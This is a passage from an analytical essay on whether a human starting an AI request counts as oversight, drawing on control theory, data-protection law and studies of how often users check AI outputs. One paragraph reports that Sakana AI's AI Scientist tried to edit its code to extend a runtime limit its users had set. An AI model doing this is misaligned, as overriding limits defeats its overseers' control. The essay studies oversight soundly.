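1. The system acts only when somebody calls it.
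2. People make the calls.
3. So people can stop the system, by no longer calling it.
4. So people oversee the system.

OpenAI made a related claim in 2025, when it announced that ChatGPT could act as an agent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) quotes the company telling users "you're always in control". OpenAI's reasons were that ChatGPT asks permission before consequential actions and that the user can stop it at any point. This claim is stronger than the one above because ChatGPT asks for permission during the task, but it too rests partly on the user's ability to stop the agent.

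### The missing premise

The first premise is true of the model, but at the parcel company software makes the calls. The premise isn't true of the whole job, which runs every night without anyone calling it. The first two premises are plainly true together only when somebody types each request, as the man with the rice did.

A defender can answer that some person's decision lies behind every call, and that this is enough because reversing the decision ends the calls. That is mostly right, since somebody could stop the calls at almost any time, but that isn't always the person who started them. The engineer may have left the company, and a ChatGPT user can stop only her own requests. Stopping the calls also ends the good replies along with the bad ones, and it can't recall a tracking link that a customer has already received.

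The argument fails at its last step, from being able to stop the system to overseeing it. Whoever was in charge of the job in August could have switched it off on the night of the insulin message, but didn't know there was a reason to. The argument needs a further premise, that somebody who can stop the system learns in time when to stop it.

Passi and Singh similarly argue that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what an agent has done or when to pause it. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers give coding agents ordinary laboratory tasks and examine the outputs and logs. In their account, oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention. The power to start and stop requests is a form of control, but it doesn't provide the knowledge, observation or timely intervention that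 oversight also requires.

The extra premise makes the argument much better, but the way a request started is poor evidence for that premise. The man with the rice would notice a strange answer because he reads it. People tend to look at what they have asked for, so a typed request is some evidence that a person will see the output. Providers rely on this habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that much of the oversight of chat services falls to users, because providers warn them that the system makes mistakes and recommend that they check its responses. We can't infer from this advice how many people do check.

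### What a start does and doesn't establish

A human start does show that someone can stop the requests by withdrawing their cause, which is useful. One person at the parcel company can end 600,000 calls a night, whereas the author of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually can't stop it after releasing it.

The provider's records usually also link a name to the request, because they show which account sent it. The name may be enough to decide who pays. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) notes that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge and intention.

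*Don't blame me* (2026) describes a similar second requirement for moral responsibility: a person must have understood the situation well enough, as well as having caused the outcome. In its experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants with a meaningful choice. The engineer caused the August replies but knew little about them. If his employer blames him just because his name is on the job, he becomes what Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures that other people shaped.

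The instructions in a request also state its purpose in advance, so a later reader can judge the output against that purpose. If the furniture shop's program requests "complaint, praise or other" and the model returns "praise" for a furious comment, the label is wrong by the shop's own standard. But stating a purpose or a limit doesn't ensure that the system follows it. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research, in which users could limit how long an experiment ran. The people who had started the system found through testing that when some experiments took too long, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

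Everything else that oversight needs happens after a person starts the request. When she sends it, the output doesn't exist yet, so she can't know what the output contains or find a mistake in it. She can correct the output before it has an effect only if it is held until she has looked at it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers this interval between output and effect the most consequential time for oversight. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the interval as the time when an operator can still step in. At the parcel company, someone could have stepped in at any point from the night until the morning, but nobody did. With an agent, there may be no such interval. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that asks the user only after doing something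 irreversible is notifying her of an action she can no longer control.

### Tracking and tracing

Before chatbots were common, philosophers studied how starting a system relates to controlling it because of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once somebody launches them. Many governments and scholars agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but no one had a detailed theory of what that meant until Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, proposed one. They argue that a human presence is not enough, citing an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

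The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however much software stands between the people and the effects. A system tracks a reason only if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. They adapt this counterfactual test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

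The parcel company's job fails this test. It sent the customer a tracking link when her parcel contained insulin, and it would have done the same if the parcel had contained socks. The company had a strong moral reason to treat the two cases differently, and the job did not respond to that reason.

Asking who started the job would not have shown us this. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, which applies the account to cars, explains that tracking depends more on how far the system's behaviour changes with the controller's reasons than on a causal link between controller and system. Starting a job is a causal link, so a person can start one without the system tracking their reasons.

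Tracing is more favourable to the argument from initiation. It requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold those effects against her. The name comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who can't control the car when it crashes but whose responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. An early decision can therefore count, and the engineer can't excuse himself by saying he was asleep.

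How much he understood when he made the decision matters, and in June he knew nothing about the medicines. Whoever signed the pharmacy contract may never have heard of the job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap in the military. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the tracing condition, even though somebody launched the weapon. An investigator can start from a record of who made a request, but he may find no one there who understood the system. The two philosophers also insist that tracing is for more than assigning blame afterwards, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm.

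In the weapons debate, some critics, including Peter Asaro, held that control always requires a human operator who takes a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Another scholar, Roorda, replied that humans could keep control without such an operator if commanders had followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control need not be close to the effects in time or space, but they doubt that commanders understand these weapons well enough for existing procedures to be enough.

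On their account, then, having a person start each action is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Even Asaro's position does little to help the parcel company. His operator decides on each attack separately, shortly before it happens, whereas the engineer made one decision in June that led to 54 million calls.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

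- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does merely watching.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to know what to do and when.
- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

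Epistemic access includes knowing when to stop, the premise missing from the argument. Of the four conditions, starting a request gives a person only some causal power, since she can choose not to send the next one. The other three depend on the person and on what she does afterwards, so people who all started their own requests can differ greatly in how well they meet the conditions.

| Condition | The man who reads the answer about rice | The engineer while his job runs at night | A user who wants a harmful output and gets it |
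|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | yes, he can ignore the answer | over later calls, if he still works there | yes |
| Epistemic access | partly, if he knows something about food | no | yes |
| Self-control | yes | no, he is asleep | yes |
| Fitting intentions | yes | probably | no |

The user in the last column is the worst case for anyone who relies on requesters for oversight, because he lacks only the wish to stop. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, concedes that designers may be unable to prevent such people from overseeing badly.

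Honest requesters can have conflicting aims too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who uses an AI system to choose the best job applicants and is also supposed to check it for unfairness. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite applicants who look weaker, her two roles conflict. Similarly, a person who asks for a report at five o'clock because it is due at six has a reason not to find anything wrong with it.

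Two of the same researchers, Kevin Baum and Markus Langer, later joined a larger group that defined oversight more strictly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally". An organisation has to give the role to particular people and train them for it. By that definition the man with the rice isn't overseeing anything, however carefully he reads. That seems too strict for a question about leftovers, and the framework is meant for high-risk uses anyway. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that depends on the setting, so his reading can count for something. They also admit that their conditions are more helpful for judging whether oversight is effective than for deciding whether something is oversight at all.

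### What late notice costs

If nobody checks outputs before they take effect, the harm continues until someone notices it and stops the system. A rough estimate of the number of harmful outputs in the meantime is:

harmful outputs before a stop = requests per day × harm rate × days until someone notices

The invented provider handles one billion requests a day, and one output in a million is seriously harmful, so it produces 1,000 seriously harmful outputs a day. If the problem is noticed after ten days, there will have been 10,000 of them, compared with 1,000 after one day and about 42 after one hour. Preventing all the harm would require a person or system to catch each of these outputs before it takes effect.

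The numbers are smaller at the parcel company, but the delay may be longer. Suppose that after the pharmacy contract begins, 20 of the 200,000 daily messages, or one in 10,000, are about medicine a customer urgently needs. If a manager first hears of the problem after 30 days, 600 of these customers will have received a tracking link.

The formula assumes that the harm rate is steady and that the system is switched off as soon as someone notices the harm. If switching it off takes two more days, the formula has to include those days. It is also of little use for harms so serious that even one case is unacceptable.

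Who started the requests does not change the result. It can affect what happens after someone notices a harmful output, but less than one might expect. The provider's 1,000 harmful outputs a day may go to 1,000 different people. If each of them quits the service at once, nearly a billion requests will still arrive the next day, and about one in a million outputs will still be harmful. Only the provider can stop the harm for everyone. It is very unlikely to shut down the whole service to do so, and to block only the harmful kind of output, it would need to know what that kind is.

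The delay is a known weakness of overseeing a system from a distance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares approving every decision with setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. Approval gives the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. The second approach works at large scale but "sees individual harm late". The length of the delay depends partly on how many outputs people read.

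### Oversight without reading every output

People could oversee AI services without reading each output if the services had safeguards like those for medicines and cars. Medicines are closely overseen even though nobody watches every patient take them. Companies have to test a medicine before they can sell it, regulators limit its use, and doctors and patients report side effects, which sometimes lead to its withdrawal. Cars have crash tests, speed limits and recalls.

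In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard human approval of every AI action as one extreme model of oversight. They argue that in most settings it removes much of the benefit of automation, so the human either approves actions without scrutiny or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. They prefer audits before and during use, and monitoring that calls in a person when a system departs from its expected behaviour. They also recommend methods from safety engineering, such as fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set threshold.

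The parcel company already has a simple fail-safe, since messages that score below 3 get the general reply with a phone number. A nightly limit on AI calls would be a circuit breaker.

Both accounts of control allow this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system may track the reasons of designers or legislators instead of its operator's. They add that changing the surroundings can help, for example by giving self-driving cars a separate lane so they never meet a cyclist. Gaube and colleagues recommend a layer of oversight in which developers watch a system's behaviour over many tasks and then retrain or redesign it.

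The defence answers the objection that oversight means reading everything, but it doesn't show that a human start is proof of oversight. Patients start every dose of a tablet themselves and drivers start every journey, yet no regulator would accept this in place of a trial or a crash test. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose automatically, and regulators can test those too. Testing and complaints still work when no person starts each use, whereas a human start without them is evidence only that somebody wanted the medicine.

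Anyone who defends an AI service in this way therefore has to show that the tests, limits and complaints exist and work. Complaints are likely to be the weak part, because people can only complain about errors they notice. A patient with a rash and a driver whose brakes fail both know that something is wrong, and the woman waiting for her insulin would surely complain. But a customer whose angry comment went into the furniture shop's chart as praise will never find out, and neither will a job applicant whose letter a model summarised badly.

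Companies can test whether human oversight works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control, and recommends explicit tests of whether reviewers have the power to do their job. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes measuring whether people detect problems, how well and how quickly they intervene, and whether the system recovers. For example, a company could put fifty invented messages about missing medicines into the nightly job and count how many reach a person before morning.

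Providers don't seem to think that having a human start a request is enough for oversight. Anthropic studied how people use agents, including its coding agent, Claude Code. In the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping had risen from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The company's central conclusion was that effective oversight of agents will require new forms of monitoring after release.

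### When each requester sees nothing wrong

Some harms would go unnoticed even if every requester read every output carefully. Suppose 10,000 landlords each ask a model to rank ten equally suitable applicants for a flat, five from one ethnic group and five from another. The model places members of the first group in the top half 55 percent of the time and members of the second 45 percent.

A landlord's top five will contain, on average, 2.75 people from the first group and 2.25 from the second. She will usually see three and two, or two and three, and either split looks fair. Over all 10,000 rankings, the first group gets 27,500 places in the top half and the second gets 22,500. Chance alone would rarely move either total more than a few hundred from 25,000.

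Each landlord may have causal power, self-control and good intentions, and know all she needs to about her own ten applicants. But none of them has epistemic access to the harm, because it isn't in any one list, and adding careful landlords doesn't change that. Somebody has to collect the rankings and compare them, which is why Gaube and colleagues assign problems such as unfairness between groups to people who study combined data over days or weeks. The number of days in the late-notice formula keeps growing until someone does this.

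When people start each request separately, such a harm can even be harder to find, because the evidence is scattered. The parcel company has all its job's outputs in one place and could search them in an afternoon. The landlords' rankings are on 10,000 different screens, so perhaps only the provider could collect them.

Reviewers who can see the whole pattern also need the power to act on it. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that students from disadvantaged backgrounds were disproportionately affected, which no student could have learned from her own results. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

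## What does the law accept as human involvement?

When lawmakers and regulators ask whether a person took part in a decision, they look for the power that Ofqual's advisers lacked, among other things. The four most relevant sets of rules are the EU's data protection law, the British version of it, the EU's AI Act and California's rules on automated decisions.

One hypothetical case can test all four. A recruiter uploads 400 job applications to an AI tool, presses start and goes to lunch. While she is away, the tool scores the applications and emails 350 refusals, and she never looks at the output.

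### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone.

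The GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, so Article 22 clearly covers decisions like the 350 refusals. The employer's best argument is that the refusals were not based "solely" on automated processing, since a person uploaded the files and pressed start.

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing a role for somebody. If a person routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, wrote in 2019 that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, and must have the "authority and competence" to go against it. The recruiter may have had the authority and the competence, but she didn't weigh up the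 recommendation, and starting the process isn't enough human involvement under Article 22.

That doesn't always make the refusals illegal. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to draw up a shortlist, so a large enough volume can justify having no reviewer. An employer with 400 applicants would struggle to show that it needed the software. Even if it succeeded, the applicants could still give their side, contest the refusal and ask for a person to intervene.

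In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which a person acts on an automatically calculated score. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every application for a consumer loan. The EU court was also concerned that accepting SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in protection, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it to the applicant.

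A bank clerk's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't take the score outside Article 22. But the court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it, so a bank whose clerks sometimes depart from the score could argue that it doesn't meet that test.

In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after poor customer reviews, and closed them permanently if the poor reviews continued. The authority found these decisions fully automated, even though customers' reviews set off some of them. Uber has appealed. It told the press that the fine was "disproportionate" and that people now take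 part in such decisions (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*).

The EU may still change Article 22. The European Commission has proposed allowing fully automated decisions in certain circumstances, but the member states' first draft removed this proposal, according to *Datenschutz-Reform* on the German site netzpolitik.org. The member states agreed their position on the whole reform on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has also agreed a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article applies until the negotiations finish.

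### The UK's meaningful involvement test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording has applied since February 2026.

Under draft guidance from the regulator, the ICO, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the rules on automated decisions still apply if a person only enters the data and the system then decides. Designing the system doesn't count as human involvement either, because it happens long before any decision about a real person. For involvement to count, someone has to consider the relevant data and assess the decision before it takes effect, and must have the training to understand the system and the authority to change the result.

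She must also do this for every decision. The ICO rejects spot checks because the unchecked decisions had no human involvement. An organisation that wants to call its significant decisions human therefore has to review all of them.

A decision made in advance can count as human if the software only applies a fixed rule. For example, when a business chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the ICO considers that a human made the decision. The standing order at a bank is similar, but the recruiter's tool evaluates people she knows nothing about.

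Most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but he concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though he clicked the button for each one. A successful candidate in the same process may have had a proper review. The candidates the tool marks down are then the least likely to get one, although they have the most to lose from its mistakes.

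British law is more lenient than EU law when a decision lacks enough human involvement. A British employer may let an AI tool reject applicants if the employer tells them about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If an officer starts a process and could have stopped the result but never looks at it, the decision would probably pass as human-involved, since the officer only needs to have the opportunity, not use it. This is the only one of these rules under which starting a process comes close to counting as human involvement.

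The guidance isn't settled. The consultation on the ICO's March 2026 draft closed in May, with a final version due in the summer and a statutory code not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Ministers can also make regulations saying that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful involvement. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

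### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor how the system works.

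Tools that filter job applications are on the Act's high-risk list. Pressing start would not satisfy these articles, because the employer needs a trained person who can interpret the scores and override them. But if the recruiter is that person, the text doesn't clearly forbid her from going to lunch while the tool runs. Article 14 covers what a system must enable people to do, in proportion to the risk, and neither article requires somebody to read every refusal before it goes out. The Act does require case-by-case checking for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

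None of this binds the employer yet. The high-risk duties had been due in August 2026. The EU adopted amendments to the Act on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the recruitment tool and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An employer can't rely on the delay, because the GDPR already applies to the same refusals.

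### California's definition

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules in 2025, and the duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Under the rules, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

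The recruiter fails the second part, whatever her training and rank. Her employer must therefore tell applicants about the tool before using it, explain its use to those who ask and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

| Rule | What a person has to do | Status in late 2026 | Is it enough to start the process and never look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | weigh up the result, with authority and competence to change it | in force, reform under negotiation | no |
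| UK Articles 22A to 22D | assess each decision before it takes effect | in force since February 2026, guidance issued in draft | no |
| UK rule for the intelligence services | have an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | enacted in 2025 | probably, if the opportunity was real |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | oversee the system, with training, authority and support | applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | no, but nobody has to read every output |
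| California's rules | understand and analyse the output, with authority to change the decision | duties start in January 2027 | no |

### Most requests fall outside these rules

The man who asked about rice was making a decision about his own dinner, and no one has a legal duty to check the answer. The furniture shop's script labels comments for a chart, which changes nothing for the customers who wrote them. Similarly, the ICO says that a video service that recommends films without any human involvement makes solely automated decisions, but that they are rarely significant. California's list of significant decisions covers lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The AI Act has a different list, which doesn't include using a chatbot to draft emails.

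These rules can still apply when somebody types a request into a chatbot. A landlord who asks a model to rank ten applicants, and rejects the lower five without opening their applications, has probably let it make a significant decision under British law. The ICO lists access to housing among the things to consider when judging whether a decision is significant. The AI Act's high-risk list doesn't include private lettings. California's rules cover housing, but they apply only to businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, which excludes most small landlords.

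The parcel company's job is harder to classify. Sending a tracking link is not normally a significant decision, but it might be for someone waiting for insulin. In its draft, the ICO recognises that similar decisions can affect some people far more than others, and it advises organisations that can't confidently identify those people to apply the safeguards to everyone. The company clearly couldn't identify them, but the advice applies only if choosing a reply to a customer counts as a decision about that customer, and a lawyer could argue either side.

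### Can a human oversight rule do harm?

The British and Californian rules both give companies a financial incentive to employ a reviewer, even one who never catches a mistake. A company that can show meaningful human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions, and so avoids the duties to inform people and hear their objections. Article 22 works in much the same way.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) takes this worry further. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them (see the later section on people who must approve more than they can read). Second, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of the algorithm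 by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The official's presence gives a false sense of security and draws attention away from whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

In the 2016 Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen a risk score from a commercial program whose method Loomis couldn't inspect. The state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using the scores if they came with written warnings about their limits and didn't determine the sentence. The court allowed this partly because judges kept their discretion, even though neither the judge nor the defendant could examine the program.

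Defenders of these rules can reply that Green's argument is strongest against vague ones. It is easy to fake compliance with a duty to provide "human oversight", but an auditor can check duties about competence, authority and time. She can ask for training records and find out whether the reviewer has ever overturned a result. If the log shows that he approved 350 refusals in seven minutes, he spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The ICO's work on recruitment was a partial audit of this kind, and it found human involvement that was mainly nominal.

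The reply is a good one, but current law supports only part of it. All four main rules, read with their guidance, call for competence and authority, but none sets a minimum time for each decision. Time may be the most important requirement when a reviewer has hundreds of cases waiting. An audit of this kind also shows only that a reviewer was in a position to catch mistakes, not that he catches them. Green's proposal addresses this second weakness by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before the system goes into use. This is stricter than the existing rules, but a legislator could add the evidence requirement to any of them.

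Badly specified duties can also harm the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Passi and Singh apply to AI agents. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares a human operator who takes the blame for a failure, and so protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the early blame fell on the operators although a control-room light had misled them. The light showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close, not that the valve had closed.

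A rule that requires a named overseer could put the recruiter in the same position. Data protection fines normally fall on the organisation, as Uber's did, rather than on her. But her employer can discipline her for 350 refusals that carry her name, even if it gave her an hour to deal with 400 applications.

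## Do the people who ask check the answer before they act on it?

For most AI requests, the law doesn't require anybody to check the output, so any check is up to the person who asked. She is often the only person who sees it. (Outputs that go straight into a database don't have even that reader, and staff who approve other people's outputs all day work under different pressures.)

The man with the rice checks the answer only if he compares it with something else, such as what he already knows about leftovers or the advice on a food safety website. If he only reads it, he can tell whether it contradicts itself, but not whether the number of days is right.

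Researchers have asked people whether they check answers, examined records of what they typed and clicked, and given them wrong answers to see what they do. These kinds of evidence are best considered separately, because people may not check as often as they say, and chat records can miss checks made elsewhere.

### What people say

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. In the survey, 66 percent of employees said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. That figure includes everyone who didn't answer "never" when asked how often they had done this. Twenty-four percent answered "rarely" and 42 percent "sometimes" or more often. A person who skipped one check counts the same as a person who skips them all,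 so the figure doesn't measure the share of outputs that go unchecked.

On average, only about half of employees said they engage critically with AI most of the time or always, for example by checking that an output is accurate before using it. Fifty-six percent said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Students were less careful, and 76 percent of those who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it.

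The survey's main weakness is that it relied on self-reports. It was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues think it may still understate careless use because people like to look responsible. Respondents could also have taken "evaluating" to mean anything from a quick glance to an hour in a library. The interviews began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, so the answers describe experience with older models.

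In a study presented at the 2025 CHI conference, Lee and colleagues collected 936 specific examples of generative AI use from 319 knowledge workers. The main result, according to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), was that workers who were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability to do it or to evaluate the output reported more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also reports that frequent users described less mental effort and that participants saw their work as shifting from "doing" to "overseeing".

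If that pattern holds generally, people who use AI because they can't do a task themselves are probably among the least likely to check the result. But Lee and colleagues relied on workers' own accounts of how critically they had thought. The correlation may also exist simply because people trusted the AI most on easy tasks, where there was little to check.

### What logs show

Browsing logs don't depend on people's memory or honesty, but they cover only what happens on the screen. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults who agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked a source link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits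 to those pages and 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

In about nine visits out of ten, the searcher did not next open any of the listed pages, which might have confirmed or contradicted the summary. Some of these people may have known enough to judge the summary themselves, and others searched again or went to a site they already trusted. A click isn't necessarily a check either, since people also click to read more or to buy something. So the 1 percent measures how often people open the cited sources, and gives only a rough idea of how often they check the summary.

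The difference between 8 and 15 percent doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking. Google produced a summary for 53 percent of searches with ten words or more, but for only 8 percent of those with one or two words. People who type a long question may want only a short answer. Pew also ran the searches again in April instead of recording the pages as people saw them, and some summaries may have changed, appeared or disappeared by then.

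For *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used an AI model to look for 11 habits in 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in January. In 12.3 percent of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. In these conversations, people were more likely than in others to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (by 14.5 points), but less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points). A carefully written request is therefore poor evidence that the person will check the result.

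Anthropic suggests that people may question polished work less because it looks finished. It also points out that chat logs don't record checks made elsewhere. This is a particular problem for artifacts, because people normally test code and share documents outside the chat. Unrecorded checks could account for the whole difference of three or four points.

The sample includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it also leaves out people who ask one question and leave, as the man with the rice did. In 85.7 percent of the sampled conversations, people built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on. That figure would probably be much lower for all requests. Some of the checks in the log are also weak. A user who asks Claude to explain its reasoning may spot a bad argument, but the explanation comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

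### What people do with wrong answers

Experimenters can plant a wrong answer and see whether people catch it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

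In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone in a laboratory and 238 others could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8 percent of the time.

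That number exaggerates how often people gave up their own judgement. Many of them would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway, and someone who thinks "10 cents", asks, and reads "10 cents" counts as having followed the AI. The people who asked may also have been the ones who found the puzzle hard. It is safer to compare everyone who had access to the chatbot with the people who worked alone. Those working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0 percent when the chatbot was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. A wrong chatbot therefore lowered the share solved by about 14 percentage points, even counting the puzzles on which nobody consulted it. Access also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

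Karnofsky expected a tool to be safer partly because it would show its reasoning. In this experiment, the wrong answers came with reasons, and most people who saw these answers accepted them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations alone didn't reduce overreliance.

Haste doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the second experiment, with 485 people, those who had 30 seconds per puzzle adopted the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for those without a time limit.

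Motivation made more difference. In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, some people received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent among the others, and accepted slightly more of the right ones. So people can check when they have a reason to. But this group still did worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, solving 45.5 percent of the puzzles instead of 64.2 percent.

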